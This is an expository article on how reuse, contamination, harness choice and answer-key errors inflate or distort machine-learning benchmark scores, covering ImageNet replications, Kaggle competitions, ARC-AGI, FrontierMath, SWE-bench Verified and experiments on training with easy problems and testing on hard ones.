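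The version with the 11.8-point drop was harder than the original even though it had been matched to it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its measured frequency was partly luck. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, some of the new photographs got into the test through lucky measurements and were harder to recognise than their measured frequencies suggested.

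When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the old photographs had an average frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the tests.

Unlike the image researchers, the arithmetic company from the earlier example can generate new eight-step problems with the same program that made the old ones, so the part of any score drop caused by a change in difficulty should be close to zero. A company that hires people to write new reasoning problems can't be sure they will be as hard as the old ones. It should test its starting model on the new problems along with the trained one, since a harder test should usually lower both scores.

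### A fresh test in every competition

The cleanest way to get a fresh copy of a test is to collect more questions than necessary at the start, split them at random and keep some secret. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but Kaggle creates one for every competition by holding back the private part of the test for the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, notes that the public leaderboard shows each participant's highest public score, so the displayed scores partly reflect good luck from the start.

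*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy. In 33 of them, the two scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a contest about robots recognising floor surfaces, and its organisers confirmed that the public and private questions were not a clean random split.

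The best submissions have usually been tuned the most, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth by public score. They found little sign of overfitting in two of the four largest competitions. In the other two, public scores were off by about one point: too high in a contest about insurance purchases and too low in one about speech recognition.

They then tested whether chance could explain the gaps by calculating, for each submission, how often a new random split of the test would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than this calculation predicts, especially among the top tenth, and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect from overfitting. However, the insurance contest had almost 200,000 test questions, and on a test that size even a trivial difference is statistically significant.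 The calculation also ignores that many teams submitted similar models. There was probably some overfitting, usually worth less than a point.

Small tests fared worse. Two other contests, one with only 90 public questions and the other with about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, had substantial gaps among the top submissions. A hard reasoning test with a few hundred problems is closer in size to these outliers than to the insurance contest, so the reassuring average may not apply to it.

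Individual teams can overfit noticeably too. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in simulated data. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. For this reason, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, ranks them by private scores. Private scores can also be higher than public ones by luck. When Blum and Hardt plotted the 50 leading entries in a photograph-rating contest, most did slightly better on the private questions, apparently because the public part contained a few more hard ones.

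### Similar models make similar mistakes

Why does so much reuse do so little harm? The best-supported explanation is that the models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, took 66 ImageNet models and compared every pair. They counted two models as agreeing on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. If errors were independent, models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would agree with probability

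$$a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

which averages 62% over the pairs. The real average was 85%. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of the photographs right, and all of them got the same 4.7% wrong.

This matters because luck in the choice of questions can change the order of two models only through questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two equally good models differ in this way on a share $d$ of all questions. The typical gap that luck creates between their scores on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{d/n}$. On a 200-question test, the gap is 4.3 points if they differ on 37% of questions, as independent models of this accuracy would, but 2.7 points if they differ on 15%. Checkpoints from the same training run might differ on only 3%, and the gap would then be 1.2 points. When a developer picks the best of many similar models, the selection therefore inflates the winner's score less than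 it would with independent models.

Mania and colleagues calculated how similarity between models affects the number that can be tested reliably on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs. Ignoring similarity, a developer can test about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, and be 95% sure that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the agreement between pairs of models raises that number about fourfold. It rises to around 100 million if one also assumes that some photographs are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. The real models agree even more than these assumptions imply, so the true number may be higher still.

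Agreement was also high among models from an automatic search that used earlier scores to decide what to try next. The 20 best had an average accuracy of 96.9% and agreed on 97.6% of pictures. Most of this agreement is expected from accuracy alone, since models this accurate would agree on about 94% of pictures even if their errors were independent.

Other factors probably contribute. Researchers tend to ignore models that don't beat the record, as the Ladder algorithm does by design, and they may also forget old results. A test with many possible answers per question is also harder to overfit than one with two. Recht and colleagues say their experiments give little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

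Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that researchers often begin with the code, settings and even the trained weights of earlier winners. A team that checks the test set once may therefore be relying on thousands of earlier checks by other people. This copying makes models more alike, which limits the overfitting, but it also favours ideas that work with existing methods. A test can keep ranking such models correctly while discouraging the whole field from trying a different approach.

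### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fresh copies of a test show the combined effect of years of work by many people. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) isolated one common breach of the rules, choosing a model's settings by its test score. They repeated the following procedure 30 times for each of eight kinds of model on each of five tasks.

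1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and train one model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score, and separately the one with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two picks.

Both picks come from the same 30 models, so the difference between them measures only the advantage of looking at the test. The experiment required 36,000 trained models. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial task) and MRPC (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). The ranges cover the eight kinds of model.

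| Task | Average gain from tuning on the test (points) | Typical variation between repeats (points) | Repeats with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 48% |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 13% |

When a repeat showed no gain, it was nearly always because the same settings scored best on both sets. The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of model and task, but this is less informative than it sounds, because the settings with the best test score can never score lower on that test than the other pick. The size of the gain is more useful, and it was mostly smaller than the variation from repeating the experiment with new data and new random starts.

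Both methods ranked the eight models almost identically. The order was the same on three tasks, including MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, but those models were too close to separate. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it.

That conclusion holds only if everyone tunes on the test. On MRPC, XLNet beats ALBERT when both are tuned on the same set, whichever set that is. But ALBERT tuned on the test scores 85.7%, and XLNet tuned on the validation set scores 84.8%, so comparing those two scores wrongly puts ALBERT ahead. Searches for side effects often involve a similar mismatch. The trained model may be the best of many attempts, while the starting model had only one. If the team used the confidence test to choose the trained model, a one-point rise in that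 score may come entirely from that choice.

The experiment also tests only a mild form of tuning. The settings were random, whereas a person or a smarter search program would use each score to decide what to try next. Thirty attempts is a small number, although a check with 100 attempts on one model gave similar results. Each repeat began with fresh data, so overfitting could not build up across research groups.

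### Language models and the limits of a fresh copy

With image tests, researchers mostly worried about choices guided by test scores. Language models learn from so much web text that they may also have seen the test questions in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of similar problems. These are some of the models whose scores dropped most on GSM1k.

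| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

Most of these drops are too large to be due to chance, but they are the largest on the list and are not typical. Even these models kept most of their scores on problems they could not have memorised. Memorised answers, training data that resembled GSM8K and slightly harder new problems could all have contributed to the drops.

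A fresh copy can't detect every advantage that developers gain from knowing a test. A lot of practice with multiple-choice questions helps a model equally on old and new multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied the effect of such practice, which they call training on the test task, in 56 language models. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers' reports had begun to mention it.

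Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a math test. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

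They checked this explanation by giving older models the extra practice and comparing them with the same models before it. The models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K after the practice, gaps much like those between newer and older models. When both versions then had the same further practice, the gaps vanished again.

Another check makes it unlikely that memorised questions explain the newer models' lead, at least on MMLU. ARC and HellaSwag, two other tests with four possible answers, are usually scored by which full answer the model gives the highest probability of following the question. Newer models had almost no advantage under this method. When the researchers instead listed the answers as choices A to D, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so memory of their content can't explain the change. Most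 of the apparent gain in knowledge was skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K could have reflected a real skill that older models were also able to learn, since practice on 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach mathematics. The equal scores afterwards show that the lead came from this practice, but not that it was worthless. To test how far the skill extends, developers need problems that differ from the practice material in more than their numbers, such as a harder tier.

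Developers often report gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics using public problem sets that the starting model may already have been trained on. Removing those problems from the reinforcement-learning data can't undo that earlier exposure. The new training might then improve the model's recall of answers it had half memorised. Random rewards can also raise some models' scores on such sets.

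A single score on fresh problems isn't enough to show how much of a model's gain from training carries over to them. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, solved 75.4% of the GSM1k problems, but to measure how much of its gain survived, developers would also have to run the model from before that training on both the old and new tests. Suppose the earlier model would have scored 60% on the old test and 57% on the new one, and that training raised these scores to 80% and 73%. The gain would be 20 points on the old test and 16 on the new one, so most of the improvement would be real. The missing 4 points might come from memorised problems or from a difference in difficulty between the tests. Such a difference widened the gaps between models on CIFAR-10 and could just as easily narrow them on other tests.

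### Why developers do better than the worst case

Scores in the insurance contest were inflated far less than the theory for a deliberate attack allows. Teams made 24,532 submissions, and the contest had 59,657 public questions. Ignoring constant factors, the $\sqrt{k/n}$ formula gives a possible error of 64 points for a deliberate attack. For models chosen before anyone sees a score, the average excess can be at most about 1 point. The top tenth of real submissions overstated their accuracy by about 1 point, which is roughly that limit, even though thousands of competitors had reacted to their scores for months.

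The coin-flipping attack requires models with independent errors, but real models share most of theirs. The attack also uses every score, while developers look mainly at record scores.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the attacker can raise the score only by exploiting the particular test items, because every coin-flipping model is right half the time on new questions. Developers have training data and ideas that sometimes work, and Roelofs and colleagues observe that making real progress in the Kaggle contests was easier than overfitting substantially.

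This less clearly applies to a test for side effects. The arithmetic company has 10,000 problems that teach two-step arithmetic but nothing that teaches the model to judge its own answers, so it may have no reliable way to improve that judgment. In that case, if it keeps adjusting the training until the confidence score recovers, it will more easily find a version that got lucky on the test than one that is better. Because the confidence test has only 500 questions, luck could raise the score by several points.

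## Observation: secret test sets for hard reasoning

Rebuilding a test shows how far its scores could be trusted, but only after years of use. Some organisations instead keep the questions of a hard test secret from the start and run the models on it themselves. Two of the best-known examples are ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games, and FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Secrecy makes it hard to train on the hidden questions, but does much less to stop developers from preparing for similar questions. It also makes mistakes in a test harder to find.

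### Who may run what on ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition built around the test, lists the 1,000 puzzles in four groups: 400 easy public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for practice, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones.

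Anyone can download the public puzzles and train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the series, uses the semi-private puzzles to test commercial models. Those models run on their makers' computers, so the foundation has to send the questions to the companies it is testing, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, and it turns off web search because a search could leak a puzzle. The private puzzles are for competition entries that run without outside services, and only a few trusted parties have access to them.

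ARC Prize also limits scoring mostly to models from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers give a company a reason to build something better than a puzzle solver. It tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool. AI companies are among its donors, but it says they get no special access to the hidden sets and no influence over what it publishes.

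### What a gap between public and hidden scores indicates

A system that has overfitted to the public puzzles should do worse on the hidden ones, so ARC Prize compares the two scores before it verifies a result from an outside researcher. It accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier. The limit is 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 whose sets are closer in difficulty.

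Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a system's true accuracy is 75% on both sets, its score has a standard error of 4.3 points on 100 semi-private puzzles and 2.2 points on 400 public ones. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{4.3^2+2.2^2}\approx 4.8$$

points, so about one honest system in 25 would miss the 10-point limit by luck, even with sets of equal difficulty.

The precautions that protect a hidden test set can also widen the gap between public and hidden scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Some of the difference may be the usual loss on unfamiliar questions. But the semi-private run also had to use a no-retention mode of OpenAI's service that disabled the model's tools, and it took place when the service was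 failing often. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much each cause contributed.

ARC Prize also watches for the gap to narrow over the years, since that may mean the semi-private puzzles have leaked. This is a sensible check, but the gap will also narrow once models can solve nearly everything in both sets.

### Practising on look-alikes

A company can train for hidden puzzles without seeing them if they are similar to the public ones. It can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, have the model solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, argues that something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not.

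The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers and, in its reasoning, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material, but weaker evidence that its score was inflated, because the colour code has been public for years and knowing it doesn't solve a puzzle.

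For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, and the designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. The official leaderboard never shows scores on the public games. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

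An early experiment supports this caution. The foundation hired researchers to build software to help a model play three of the public games, then tried it on the others. With one program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

But the deliberate difference between the sets makes the gap between public and hidden scores harder to interpret. The paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set and allows a gap of 15 points. The foundation may have learned more from later results, but an outsider who can't play the hidden games has no way to check.

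### From near zero to the ceiling in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with first-time human players. The score for each level of a game is the ratio of the human's number of moves to the model's, squared. A model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%, and a model that never finishes the level scores 0. Later levels count for more.

At release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised results. The original results, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. Every model scored so close to zero that the revision reordered them, so the test could not yet rank models reliably. It also could not have revealed that training had damaged a model, because scores had almost no room to fall.

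Then scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, about 18 times the score of GPT-5.5 three months earlier, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of minimal conditions and 99.9% under more generous ones. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%.

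ARC Prize credited Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the game format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The article cites a second secret test, Guanghan Ning's collection of puzzle games called Witness, where Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8, but by far less. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

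Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that genre of game, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. One person's private test is also hard for others to verify. Still, this is the right kind of check. A developer who sees a large gain on one held-out test can check whether it also appears on a test of the same skill in a different format, and should be less impressed if most of the gain disappears.

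### One model, two harnesses

The same Astra model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

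ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much reasoning the model does before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the setting changes the score by as much as 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, it changes the score by about 3. So the games are saturated for Astra under one harness and still informative under the other, and a developer who wanted to know whether further training had harmed the model would learn more from the Standard harness. (The result for no reasoning beats the one for low effort, which is odd. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so some of the variation may be luck.)

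Comparing scores from different harnesses is very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

The second harness grew out of a dispute over the first. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its reasoning after each move. The model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. That is almost five times 7.8%, but the title says scores tripled, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's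 reply that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not.

His distinction is reasonable, but the episode also shows how a secret test can influence development without revealing any of its questions. OpenAI saw a disappointing score, looked for the cause and found settings that raised it. A company could also respond to a published score by changing its training, or test several versions of a model on similar games and release the best one. Doing this often enough leads to adaptive overfitting. ARC Prize slows this by controlling the runs, but companies can still adjust their models in response to the leaderboard.

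### Mistakes that nobody outside can see

FrontierMath was secret from OpenAI's competitors but largely open to OpenAI. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned the first 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a good score on the 50 held-back problems would be more convincing than the same score on the rest. The standard error on 50 problems is as much as 7 percentage points, so a modest difference between the two scores could be due to chance.

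The hardest part of the collection, Tier 4, followed in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, a surprisingly high share for a test that specialists wrote. Secrecy probably helped the errors last, because only a few people could read the problems and even fewer could solve them, whereas a public test has thousands of users, some of whom report wrong answers.

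Errors of this kind don't affect only the top of the scale. Suppose that a share $e$ of the official answers are wrong, and that a model never gives the wrong answer the test expects. A model with true accuracy $p$ then scores

$$(1-e)\,p$$

and any change in its ability looks smaller by the same factor. If the arithmetic company had wrong answers for 20% of its hard tier, a real rise from 24% to 60% would appear as a rise from 19% to 48%. The company would still notice it. A real fall of 3 points would show up as 2.4, which is easier to miss.

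A custodian can reduce the problem without publishing the test. It can pay independent experts to solve a sample of the questions, and look closely at questions where several strong models give the same answer but the answer key differs. It can also publish questions after retiring them, so that outsiders can at least judge the old set's quality.

### What an audit of a public test found

SWE-bench Verified is a public test of whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, and automatic test programs decide whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of it and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well, which is the kind of failure secrecy protects against. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

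OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are on the web. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the full set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had test programs that rejected correct solutions.

That second figure doesn't describe the whole test, since OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be faulty. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that writes correct fixes without knowing what the test programs expect could therefore lose up to 16 points, while one that remembers the original fixes could still pass. Together, the two faults reward memory over skill and make it hard to tell, near the top of the scale, whether a higher score means better programming.

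OpenAI has a commercial interest in which coding tests people trust, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But because the test is public, OpenAI's competitors can examine the same 138 problems and dispute the findings, which only a small group of people could do for FrontierMath.

### How long a hard tier stays hard

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at launch. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set (42 of the 43 problems). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, about fourteen months after launch. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the set was corrected, but wrong answers in the original set can't explain a change of that size.

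ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half a year if one counts Astra's score on its maker's harness. ARC Prize had planned to release a new version about once a year. Replacements are also expensive. The foundation set up a game studio, and 486 people tried out 414 candidate games to produce the final 135.

Saturation depends on the model, however. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026.

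| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | not listed |

No version separates the top three models by much. ARC-AGI-2 is still useful for testing Claude Haiku 5.5 because the model's score could rise or fall a long way, whereas its ARC-AGI-3 score could hardly show any harm. For Beam 1.0, even the 2019 version leaves plenty of room for the score to move. A developer should therefore choose a hard tier by how its own model scores, since a tier's reputation mostly reflects how the strongest models score.

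The arithmetic company can easily make new tiers by adding steps. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model will solve about 92% of eight-step problems ($0.99^8$), which leaves little room to detect further gains, but only about 53% of 64-step problems ($0.99^{64}$). As with any replacement test, the company should also run its older models on the longer problems.

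## Experiments: training on easier problems and testing on harder ones

If the arithmetic company has tiers of problems of different lengths, it can train a model on two-step problems alone and see up to what length the model improves. Researchers have run versions of this experiment with physics, programming, puzzles and general knowledge. They disagree about how far training on easy problems improves performance on harder ones, partly because they measured difficulty differently and looked at different tiers.

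### Deciding which problems are hard

Few collections of questions come with a count of steps, so researchers have often sorted questions by school grade, expert rating or length. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the mistakes of thousands of language models instead. They relied on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives every test-taker an ability $a$ and every question a difficulty $b$. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

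$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The table shows what happens when training raises a model's ability by one unit.

| Ability minus difficulty, before training | Chance before | Chance after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
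| −3 | 5% | 12% | 7 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

The same improvement in ability raises the score by 23 points on questions near the model's level and by about 1 point on questions far above it. A small gain on a very hard tier may therefore reflect as much improvement as a large gain on an easier one.

Kordi and colleagues took right and wrong answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with results for thousands of open models on the same tests. For each of six datasets, they had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models, which they used to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. If every model answers every question, sorting questions by Rasch difficulty gives the same order as sorting them by how many models failed. As a check, they tested newer models that weren't used in the fit, and those models' scores fell steadily from the easiest questions to the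 hardest.

Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with this ranking. Kordi and colleagues compared them using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, the school mathematics test. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. A developer who builds a hard tier out of long or advanced-looking questions may therefore get one that isn't hard for the model.

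Sorting questions by models' mistakes makes a question with a wrong answer in the official key look extremely difficult, because good models keep "failing" it. The hardest group may therefore contain more than its share of faulty questions, and a model trained on that group would learn some wrong answers.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, ARC (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). They used seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of a model on each bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the model's score before this training.

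They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers written in advance, rather than reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers of its own.

The gains were largest when the training and test bins were adjacent in difficulty, and shrank as the gap widened. When Kordi and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, it did well on nearby easy bins, but its results worsened quickly from the middle of the range upwards. Training on the hardest BBH questions made it worse at easy ones than before training. Across the datasets, a wide gap in difficulty could push scores below the starting model's, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

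Two datasets behaved differently. On ARC, performance barely changed, whichever bin the model trained on. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across many bins, while the Llama models hardly improved on most. Kordi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possible explanation is earlier exposure to public mathematics problems.

Bins from MMLU-Pro have about 1,200 questions, but those from MuSR have only about 76, so a score on a MuSR bin has a standard error of up to 5.7 points. A surprising result from one combination of bins in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence. The fading with distance between bins is more believable because it appeared across several datasets and in models of different sizes.

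Given the losses on easy questions, a company that trains on hard ones should also hold out an easy tier. A good score on hard problems does not guarantee that the model can still solve simple ones.

These results are in tension with *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models fine-tuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models fine-tuned on hard data. If that held generally, developers could skip the expensive work of writing and checking hard training problems. But according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that training worked best at the same difficulty as the test, and Yang and colleagues (2024) found more benefit from hard data than from easy data.

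Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to human ratings of difficulty and coarse groups. If the "hard" questions are hard only for people, a model that learns from easy questions and then answers the hard ones hasn't generalized to much harder problems. Splitting the questions into only two or three groups has a similar effect, because many of the easy and hard questions then differ little in difficulty. This explanation is sensible but probably incomplete, since Hase and colleagues used model-based measures of difficulty as well as human ones.

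The two groups also emphasise different comparisons. Hase and colleagues base their main claim on comparing a model trained on easy data with one trained on hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before that training. Both claims can be true of the same results. On ARC, for example, training on easy data worked about as well for hard questions as training on hard data, because neither had much effect.

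### One experiment, three conclusions

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, ran an experiment similar to the arithmetic company's, but with graduate physics problems. Quantum field theory describes particles and forces, and its exercises involve long calculations. They had Google's Gemini models write new problems at three levels. Easy and medium problems each ask for one result and give some guidance, while hard problems have two to five linked tasks and little guidance. All three levels draw on the same list of topics, so they were meant to differ in the amount of work rather than the physics. The model being tested writes its answer as a short program, and a checker compares the program's output with the correct values.

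They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 1,000 easy problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and another by supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives the average share of correct attempts. The last three rows cover problems written by people: exercises from textbooks and courses, problems from physics manuscripts, and TPBench, a private test of theoretical physics.

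| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning on easy | Supervised training on easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Hard | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Physics manuscripts | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

After reinforcement learning, scores rose by 14.7 points on the easy tier, 16.5 on the medium tier and 0.9 on the hard tier, although that last gain quadrupled the hard-tier score. A developer would conclude that easy practice carries over completely if the medium tier were the only harder one tested, and that it hardly carries over if the hard tier were the only one.

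The Rasch model helps reconcile these readings. As a rough simplification, if we treat the problems within each tier as identical, the rise from 39.4% to 54.1% corresponds to 0.6 units of ability, and the rise from 26.7% to 43.2% to 0.7 units. A gain of that size would raise the hard-tier score from 0.3% to about 0.6%. Woodward and colleagues measured 1.2%, with an uncertainty of 0.5 points. The tiny rise is therefore no smaller than expected if the whole improvement had carried over to hard problems.

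These results don't show that the improvement carried over in full. The starting score of 0.3% has an uncertainty of 0.2 points, and moving it within that range changes the calculation a lot. The share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in five tries rose from 1.1% to 3.6%, equivalent to two more problems out of 80. One or two unusually easy problems could account for much of that increase.

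This is a floor effect, meaning that scores are so close to zero that they hardly reflect real differences in ability. Under the Rasch model, a small gain in ability raises a score of 0.3% by about 80 times less than it raises a score of 39.4%. A floor can also hide damage, since the hard-tier score could have fallen by no more than 0.3 points. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores had the same problem. To find out how far the gain extends, Woodward and colleagues would need a tier between medium and hard on which the starting model scores perhaps 10%.

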